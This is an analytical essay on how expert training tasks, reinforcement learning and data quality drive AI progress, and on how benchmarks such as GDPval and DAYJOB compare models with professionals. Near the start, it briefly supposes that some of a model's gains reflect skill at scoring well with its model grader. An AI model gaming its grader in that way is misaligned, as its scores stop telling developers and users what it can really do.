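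This is good evidence that training on some professions can help in others, but most of the overall gain came from avoiding complete failures. Before training, the model scored zero on 54 of the 220 tasks. After the third round, it scored zero on only 10. Its average on the remaining tasks, calculated from the total points, rose only from about 76% to 78% (it had been 81% after the second round, when 29 tasks still scored zero). Mehta and colleagues list writing the requested file among the behaviours that changed. A model that never saves its spreadsheet fails the task in any profession, so learning to save it helps in all of them, even if the model learns nothing new about insurance or law.

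GPT-5.4 Mini, an inexpensive model, graded both the reinforcement learning tasks and the GDPval tasks. Part of the improvement may therefore be skill at getting high scores from that grader.

Developers can also rely less on transfer by covering more professions from the start. *WorkGenesis* (2026) used an AI model to invent 20,000 pieces of work across 65 occupations and attempt them all. A smaller model trained on the records of those attempts did better than others of its size on GDPval, Mercor's APEX-Agents and a third test of professional work. Because the training covered so many occupations, this is weak evidence that skills transfer between professions. It is better evidence that broad coverage can cost less than the $19 billion illustration assumes, at least up to the level of the model that supplies the attempts.

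### Imitation and reinforcement learning

How a model trains seems to affect transfer as much as what it trains on. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples, with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task, and changed the rules or the visual appearance between training and testing. A similar rule change in banking would be raising the minimum coverage from 1.25 to 1.5 and checking whether a model still approves loans at 1.3. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes, while those trained by SFT tended to keep following the old rules. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it taught the models to answer in a consistent format.

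In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison by training copies of a pretrained model with 14 billion weights only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another practised the same problems and was rewarded for each right answer.

| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
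|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy that practised improved on every test. The copy that imitated solutions became nearly as good at mathematics, but it lost 27 points at following instructions and got worse at programming. The original model scored so low on planning that the large gains there probably reflect both copies learning to answer in the expected form. A 26-point improvement in mathematics came with a gain of only 2.6 points on the healthcare exams, which are the closest of these tests to professional knowledge.

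Reinforcement learning may do less damage than imitation because the model learns from its own answers, so its behaviour doesn't have to change as much. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problem.

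Later work weakens the contrast. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering the examples before a model imitates them. It also notes that small models trained on a stronger model's answers have sometimes reasoned better than models trained by reinforcement learning. Filtering could plausibly matter a lot, because GRPO already filters in a similar way, ignoring tasks that are too easy or too hard.

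The experiment with professional documents makes the distinction even less clear. Its first round used self-distillation. The model answers a question. A stronger model's feedback on an earlier attempt is then added to the prompt, and the model recalculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in its answer. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards these new ones, so that it responds more as it would with the feedback.

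The self-distillation round raised the average GDPval score from 57% to 74%. The score fell to 70% after the first round of reinforcement learning and reached 75% after the second. On new document questions, by contrast, self-distillation added only 2 points and the first round of reinforcement learning added 11.5. So most of the transfer to GDPval came from self-distillation, which corrects every token, as imitation does, but on the model's own attempts. Learning from its own attempts may matter more for transfer than whether the feedback is a reward.

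This affects what developers should buy from experts. A model can imitate an ideal answer, while a rubric or written critique lets it learn from its own answers. Rubrics and critiques seem the better purchase for transfer to other kinds of work. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitation did far better on the physicians' criteria than rubric training did, so a developer that mainly wants good medical answers might still prefer to buy ideal answers.

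### New ability or better odds

Reinforcement learning might raise scores without teaching a model anything it couldn't do before. That was the conclusion of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the Tsinghua University paper that Patel raised with Douglas. It relies on a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. To estimate this for one problem, researchers usually collect *n* attempts, count the number *c* that are right, and calculate

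pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. If 3 out of 20 attempts are right, for example, the chance of at least one success in five is 60%.

Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

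| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the untrained one can solve more problems if given enough attempts. The Tsinghua researchers found this pattern in several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models used lines of reasoning that the original models already produced sometimes. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers introduced new ones. If this held for office work, practice in simulated workplaces would make models more dependable at methods they already had, and new methods would have to come from demonstrations or pretraining.

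Success over many attempts can be misleading when answers are short enough to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once. Random guessing would not produce a credit memo that meets 24 criteria.

Douglas replied that the Tsinghua experiments had probably used little computing. His reply assumes that the amount of computing used in training roughly indicates how much new ability it adds. Leading developers weren't spending much on reinforcement learning then either. Patel recalled Amodei putting the figure at about $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for pretraining. Douglas said developers wanted to get the algorithms right before committing more, and that OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing on its reasoning model o3 as on o1.

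Developers have since greatly scaled up training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a 2026 model that differs from its predecessor, Kimi K3, in having much more post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. Moonshot reports consistent gains in every field. That fits Douglas's prediction that more training would keep improving models, but it doesn't answer the Tsinghua paper, because both sides expect better scores on one or a few attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly disputes the Tsinghua paper's conclusion, arguing that a suitable sequence of training tasks can take a model beyond what its original version could do. The idea is plausible, since a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward for it, but might start to solve it occasionally after practising easier ones.

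The CoreCraft experiment provides some evidence of both effects. After training, the number of Toolathlon tasks that the model solved at least once in three runs rose from 32 to 38, and the number it solved in all three rose from 10 to 19. Reliability improved more than reach, although three runs are far too few to test for the crossover.

For long jobs the distinction may not matter much. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, a model that gets 95% of steps right finishes 36% of jobs, but one that gets 50% right finishes about one in a million. Suppose training raises a model from 50% to 95%. Before training, the model could already do every step some of the time, but an employer would not have considered it able to do the job. Bricken made a similar point in conversation with Patel, saying that real tasks allow so many possible actions that much of the value lies in getting a model to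 concentrate on reasonable ones.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

In October 2026 Moonshot published a comparison that is close to a natural experiment in transfer. It planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro and didn't want the model to help hackers do more than they already could, so it removed material on cyberattacks from the training and compared the result with a version trained on that material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test, the version trained on the material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%, while Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

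*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a demanding test in which the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model then had three attempts to take control of the program with the usual defences switched on. Moonshot had noticed that this ability kept rising as it scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in mid-training, a stage in which a pretrained model is trained on further selected text. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

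Taken at face value, the scores imply a great deal of transfer. The full training raised Kimi K3's score by 57 points, and the training without security material raised it by 48. By this measure, about five-sixths of the gain came from other work, presumably mostly programming, and the two sources Moonshot blamed account for only a small part of it.

That conclusion needs several caveats. Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. The experiment shows that general practice can bring out a skill in a model already trained on text about it, which is a weaker result than teaching the skill from nothing. The filter must also have missed some material, because ordinary programming data is full of repaired security flaws. Finally, scores near 100% make the effect of removing the material look small,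 though it doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

The comparison with Kimi K3 also can't isolate the effect of any one change, since the new model had far more training of every kind. Kimi K3 seems to have been weak at hacking by the standards of the time. In tests by the British and American governments, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

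The test may also have been very small. It would have needed at least 21 tasks to produce all four scores, including the 85.7% Moonshot reported for a rival model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. If there were 21, Kimi K3 solved 7, the released model 17 and the version without the cuts 19. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, so the security material might have added anything from nothing to quite a lot. The rise from 7 to 17 is much less likely to be chance.

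Even if the transfer was as large as it looks, it was between closely related skills. Finding a flaw in code to exploit takes much the same code-reading skills as finding one to repair. Hu and colleagues also saw transfer between mathematics and programming, but not from either to law. A comparable experiment for legal work would remove every legal task from a model's post-training, keep the accounting and programming tasks, and measure how well the model could still draft a contract.

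## How much progress has come from data, and whether the returns last

Developers tend to add computing power, improve their methods and buy better tasks at the same time, so the causes of AI progress as a whole are as hard to separate as they are for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that pays professionals to write tasks wants to know how much past tasks contributed and whether the next batch will be worth as much as the last.

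### How researchers divide the gains

Researchers usually measure AI progress in terms of computing power. If a developer needs 10²⁵ operations to train a model in one year and only 2 × 10²⁴ to train an equally good one a year later, its software has become five times as efficient. Many people call this algorithmic progress, but as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, "software" here means both algorithms and data. It includes any improvement that computing power doesn't explain.

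Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability number, *C*, for each model. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* is the quality of the software. The calculation has three steps.

1. To find *k*, they compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of one generation share their algorithms and data, so they differ mainly in computing. The average *k* was 0.168.
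2. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.
3. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, so better software accounts for a little over half. Greenblatt gave Patel a similar split. He thought that matching five years of AI progress without more computing power would take about eight years of improvements in algorithms and data, which implies that these improvements supply roughly 60% of the total.

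The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate is 4 for one generation of Llama and 20 for another, and the full range is 1 to 50. The sixfold figure also doesn't measure how much experts contribute, because buying better training tasks would raise *b* in the same way as inventing a better algorithm.

Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's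 Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there adds that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

Calling progress "algorithmic" can mislead, because some of it may come from more or better training tasks. Three of the older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Post-training presumably made most of the difference, but the scores don't indicate whether Anthropic improved it with a better algorithm, more tasks or better-written ones.

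### Whether better data explains most of it

In August 2025 Millidge argued that much of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba. Qwen3 is far better, though he considers their designs and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 had learned mostly from unselected web pages, while Qwen3's developers gave it vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspected that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If he is right, some of the measured progress reflects a closer match between training and tests.

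He allowed for exceptions, chiefly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though he thought even this depended heavily on the datasets.

One reply is that a few algorithms became much more valuable as developers used more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. By Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the gain would exceed 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from adopting the transformer and from the better balance between model size and data that the Chinchilla paper recommended.

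This objection to Millidge is weaker than it seems, because both changes were public by 2022 and his claim was about roughly the three years before August 2025. The largest figure is also an extrapolation across at least five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay concludes that data and scale both matter, but that better data more likely explains why some models improved without much more training compute.

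Millidge proposed a direct test, training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same amount of computing. Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, ran a version of it. Patel told Greenblatt about the experiment in August 2026, and the results appeared in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, a small set of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a much larger web crawl. They trained small models on the combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

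| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Less computing for the same score | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better data saved about three times as much computing as better recipes. The essay describes the two gains as mostly independent, but independent gains would multiply to about 44, well above 15. The gains seem to overlap, in which case the share credited to each depends partly on which is counted first.

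The experiment was also very small. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than Anthropic's 10²⁶. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering probably helps it more than it would help a leading model. Many design improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, and an experiment this small can't measure that benefit.

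More importantly for the question about professionals, none of the text came from hired experts. The experiment also left out synthetic data and all post-training. The result supports Millidge's claim about web text, though Greenblatt would count that twelvefold gain as research. Nobody has published a comparable test for expert tasks, such as the one in Greenblatt's thought experiment.

But the experiment suggests a limit. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve the data only so much by filtering a fixed set of pages.

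### What the short lag of open models shows

Patel has another argument that data drives progress. In June 2026 he cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can copy data by asking a closed model questions and training on its answers, but it can't copy the settings and small design tricks used in training. If those mattered most, he reasoned, catching up would be harder.

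Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, works. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computing. But a strong model's answers reflect everything that made it strong, including its size and algorithms. A competitor that trains on them gets some of the benefit of all of these, so the ease of copying doesn't show that data made the original model strong.

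Competitors can learn methods too. DeepSeek published GRPO, and developers elsewhere now use it. A short lag is also what one would expect if software improves quickly for everyone. At sixfold a year, four months of progress is worth

6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8

so a developer four months behind in software could match the leader by using 1.8 times as much computing. That is a modest handicap. An average lag can also hide large differences between skills, such as Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

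The lag is better evidence of how long a developer's advantage lasts. Exclusive rights to a simulated workplace are worth less if a rival can train on the resulting model's answers a few months later, a practice called distillation. A developer that buys expert tasks may have to earn back what it spent before the copies appear. Distillation is less useful to a developer trying to surpass the best existing model, because there is no better model to copy.

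### Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying

Expert tasks are mainly useful for reinforcement learning, so their value depends on how much further training of this kind improves models. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computing power to produce an improvement as large as one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

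In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord starts from OpenAI's charts of its reasoning models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. Ord used this and a similar chart to derive a rule of thumb that going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. A model can also do better by thinking for longer before it answers, which uses compute each time someone asks a question. In the preprint version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that 100 times as much thinking typically achieves the same gain.

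Reinforcement learning thus needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does to produce the same gain. Ord estimates that a GPT-sized step takes roughly a million-fold increase in training, which implies that a roughly thousandfold increase in thinking would have the same effect.

Developers had reportedly been spending roughly $1 million on reinforcement learning, so a millionfold increase would cost about $1 trillion. Ord argued that the early gains had been affordable only because developers started from a low base. He expected most later gains to come from longer thinking, which makes a model more expensive every time someone uses it.

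His ratio depends on the training method, however. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as training continues:

score = *S* + (*A* − *S*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the computing used so far, *S* is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the computing at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80%, and *B* is 1, it reaches 50% at *M*, 74.5% with ten times as much computing and 79.4% with a hundred times as much. The last tenfold increase adds only about five points, and further training with the same recipe would never take the model past 80%.

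But training methods have different performance limits, and some reach theirs much sooner than others. A developer whose method is near its limit can often do better by changing the method than by running it for longer. Ord's figures describe how OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025 responded to more computing, and improved methods could respond better.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* partly answers Ord's worry about running costs by arguing that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast. A bank might pay a great deal for the first model that can write its credit memos, and much less a year later for one just as good. The newest and hardest tasks would still be expensive, as Ord expects.

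### What happened in 2026

Models kept improving without anything like a million-fold increase. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests using Ho and colleagues' method, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 the following September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

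That doesn't refute Ord, who was estimating what a developer gets from more reinforcement learning when nothing else changes. Developers also had better training methods and more varied tasks, and some models were bigger. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. The progress of 2026 therefore came partly from other changes, probably including better tasks.

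The cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up is also disputed. METR attributed it mostly to AI doing research. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Both speed-ups might have the same cause, the start of large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up by helping with research.

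Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different explanation. In his model, progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

A company whose researchers have AI help would also want more computing power to test their ideas. If AI multiplies labour by four, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, or about 2.9 times as fast if the company also doubles its computing power for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

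On both arguments, expert data could account for more of the progress than METR's estimate allowed. If nostalgebraist is right, the tasks that Anthropic's models practised on contributed to the progress, though the timing alone can't show how much. Tadepalli's model doesn't include data.

### Running short of tasks

The computing that a developer can usefully spend on reinforcement learning depends on the supply of tasks, because

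computing = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × operations per token

Suppose a developer has bought 100,000 professional tasks at $1,800 each, for a total of $180 million, and wants to use 1,000 times as much computing on a model of the same size. If it made the tasks ten times longer and had the model attempt each one ten times as often, it would still need ten times as many tasks. Even if the longer tasks cost no more, a million of them would cost $1.8 billion, about what the largest buyers are thought to spend on all their data in a year.

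Extra attempts also stop helping once the model has mastered a task, because the model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt succeeds. So a developer has to keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones, which take experts longer to write. When the linguist's output fell to one rubric a week at best, each rubric became at least three times as expensive at the same hourly pay.

Experts who can write useful tasks may become harder to find. A first-year analyst can write a credit memo task that a weak model fails, but a stronger model might fail only on problems that a few senior lenders would recognise. If the model eventually knows more about lending than they do, they can't reliably write a rubric for grading its work, and the developer has to rely on real-world results.

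Each round of training has to wait for those results, which can be slow. Fifty rounds take about a day if each task takes half an hour, but would take more than four years if the results took a month to arrive. Running thousands of copies at once would make each round more informative but no faster.

### How far synthetic tasks can help

AI can write many of the missing tasks, including some that are too hard for the model that writes them, because setting a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, one copy of a model can invent a borrower's accounts and hide a one-off gain in them for another copy to find. If the second copy finds it every time, the first can make the next one harder to find.

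Learning from such tasks also differs from distillation. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, in which a model produces many attempts, a checker selects the good ones, and the model trains on them. The checker provides new information, so the model can improve beyond its starting point. But the model needs some chance of succeeding to begin with, and Patel says this is why developers still buy so many expert demonstrations.

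The method works less well when the model generating the examples can't build in an answer known to be correct. It could generate a thousand fictional finance directors and label some of them evasive, but a second model trained on those examples would learn the first model's criteria for evasiveness. Someone would still have to check those criteria against real borrowers, and the bank would have to wait to see which of them repaid.

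## How models compare with professionals on tests of real work

A bank can test a model's credit memos without waiting to see whether borrowers repay, by showing a senior lender two unlabelled memos, one by the model and one by an analyst, and asking which is better. OpenAI's GDPval makes this kind of comparison for 44 occupations, and by its measure the best models overtook professionals between September 2025 and February 2026. But on several tests of longer or messier work, the best models of late 2026 fail most tasks. Much of the difference in results comes from how the tests define success.

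### How GDPval works

OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. From each sector, it took the four or five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. These include lawyers, pharmacists, concierges and private detectives, and workers in the selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. OpenAI released five per occupation, 220 in total, and its published results come from these public tasks. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, each takes a professional an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours.

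One public task on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to draw a one-page stage plot as the sound technician of a touring band. The plot shows each venue where to put the five players, their microphones and their monitors (the speakers that let performers hear themselves). The drummer's monitor goes diagonally in front, at about ten o'clock. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each needs its own connection box. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, and the monitors must run counterclockwise from stage right.

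Stage right means the performers' right, so the bass player belongs on the *left* of the page. The correct monitor order is then bass, first singer, second singer, guitar and drums.

A grader from the same occupation receives the request and two unlabelled plots, one by the technician who wrote the task and one by a model. Suppose the model mistakes stage right for the right of the page. The crew would set up the band in mirror image, so the grader should record a loss for the model even if its plot looks more professional than the technician's. If both plots are correct and equally clear, the result is a tie. If the technician left out the accordion's connection box and the model included it, the model probably wins.

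For the original results, each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. A model that wins four, ties one and loses four gets 5/9, or 56%, for the task. Graders spent an average of over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### The scores so far

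When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three such tests for Epoch AI, reports later scores, as does OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Date | Model | Won or tied |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
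| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| By May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined 74%. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each win or tie 57%, so the model was clearly past parity. Random disagreement between graders can't explain this result, because it moves scores towards parity. A shared bias could explain it, if graders consistently preferred something that models do well and clients don't much care about.

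Layout may help explain the models' scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46% on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 scored 36% on spreadsheets and 22% on plain text. The Decoder suspects that graders favored neat formatting even when the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the tasks may also differ, since some occupations produce mostly text and others mostly slides. Presentation still affected the scores, though. GPT-5's score rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to inspect its files for visual faults, among other checks.

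The scores also don't measure how bad the failures are. Other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They thought its work was better than the professional's in 23% of cases, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, which covers wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so around 2% of all its work was catastrophic. A firm might reasonably prefer an employee who writes duller reports but never fails this badly.

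Checking for such failures takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes on average. If a professional reviews every attempt and redoes the unsatisfactory ones from scratch, the expected time per task is roughly

109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes

where *w* is the share of attempts that are good enough, and the model's own working time is small enough to ignore. The model saves time only if *w* exceeds 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed professionals down, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast. If ties count as good enough, GPT-5.5's 84.9% gives 170 minutes, or about 2.4 times as fast. Even a perfect model would make them only 3.7 times as fast, as long as someone spends 109 minutes reviewing its work.

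GDPval is also easier than the jobs it samples. Scores in 2025 were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier for a model that can look up what happened online.

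### A rating with no people on the scale

OpenAI has since stopped publishing the comparison with professionals for its newest models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, highlights results on using a computer, but OpenAI published no GDPval result for the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* says that without a result from one of OpenAI's own tests of economic work, it is harder to judge how much Astra proves about AGI.

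For its July models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs this version on the public tasks. A judge compares two models' work, and the results of many such comparisons produce an Elo rating, a system that chess players also use. If model A has *d* more points than model B, the expected chance that A wins is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

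A lead of 150 points means about a 70% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full from Meta at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

None of this shows how the models compare with people, because the comparison doesn't include the professionals' work, as Brand and Burnham noted in February, when the judge was also a model. Only differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points means that it should beat that model about 82% of the time. The ratings could stay the same even if every model became much better or worse relative to professionals.

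Results from models that have taken both tests give inconsistent estimates of where professionals would fall on the GDPval-AA scale. If ties made up 14% of comparisons, as they did for GPT-5.2 Pro, and each tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.5 scores 77.9% against professionals, which is equivalent to a lead of 219 points. OpenAI gives its GDPval-AA rating as 1,494, so professionals would be at about 1,275. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 60.3% by the same method, a lead of 73 points, but its rating is only 962, which puts professionals at about 890. The two estimates differ by nearly 400 points, so the tests must be measuring somewhat different things. They use different judges and different software around the models.

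### Whole projects and messy folders

GDPval gives a model everything it needs in one long request. Three other tests give less help or set larger tasks.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI built the first from real freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, though half took less than 11.5. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. In one project, the freelancer turned photographs of a pair of earbuds into a 3D model and five animations. Human evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

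When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports a best score of 4.17%, or ten of 240 projects, as of mid-2026. Stronger models have come out since. The early scores were probably too low, because agents had only an hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. But according to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software.

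This test compares models with people, but it sets a demanding standard. Every project comes with a finished product that succeeded, so the freelancers automatically score 100%. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail some of the time, but nobody has measured how often. The evaluators agreed with each other over 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

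APEX-Agents, Mercor's test set in invented banks, consultancies and law firms, has shorter tasks, but a model has to find the relevant files among duplicates and half-finished work on other projects. The 480 tasks take an expert about two hours each on average. Most ask for a written answer, and a model passes a task only by meeting every criterion, as *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains. The best score was 24.0% when Vidgen and colleagues introduced the test in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had raised it to 30% by February. Experts did some of the tasks so that Mercor could estimate how long they take, but the headline results don't include a score for experts.

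Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) collected 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks for Surge AI's test, *DAYJOB*. They estimate that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for each healthcare task and 16.6 hours for each finance task. The requests read like ones a colleague might send, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. They come with 20 to 26 files, compared with about one in GDPval's.

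In one finance task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund, and a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send them today. The reports should be held because an employee entered a share price quoted in South African cents as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed this error. It recommended holding the reports because of two smaller pricing errors, which together came to $132,000, and said it had found no other reason to delay them. Correcting only those two errors would have left the client's accounts wrong by $25.7 million.

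Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results in September 2026, with 24.7% of its attempts passing in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. To pass, an attempt must meet every criterion in a rubric that typically has around 50. If attempts could miss a tenth of the criteria, the pass rates would be 62.4% and 58.3%. That standard is sometimes too loose because all criteria count equally, so an attempt might pass despite missing a crucial one, such as the $25.7 million figure.

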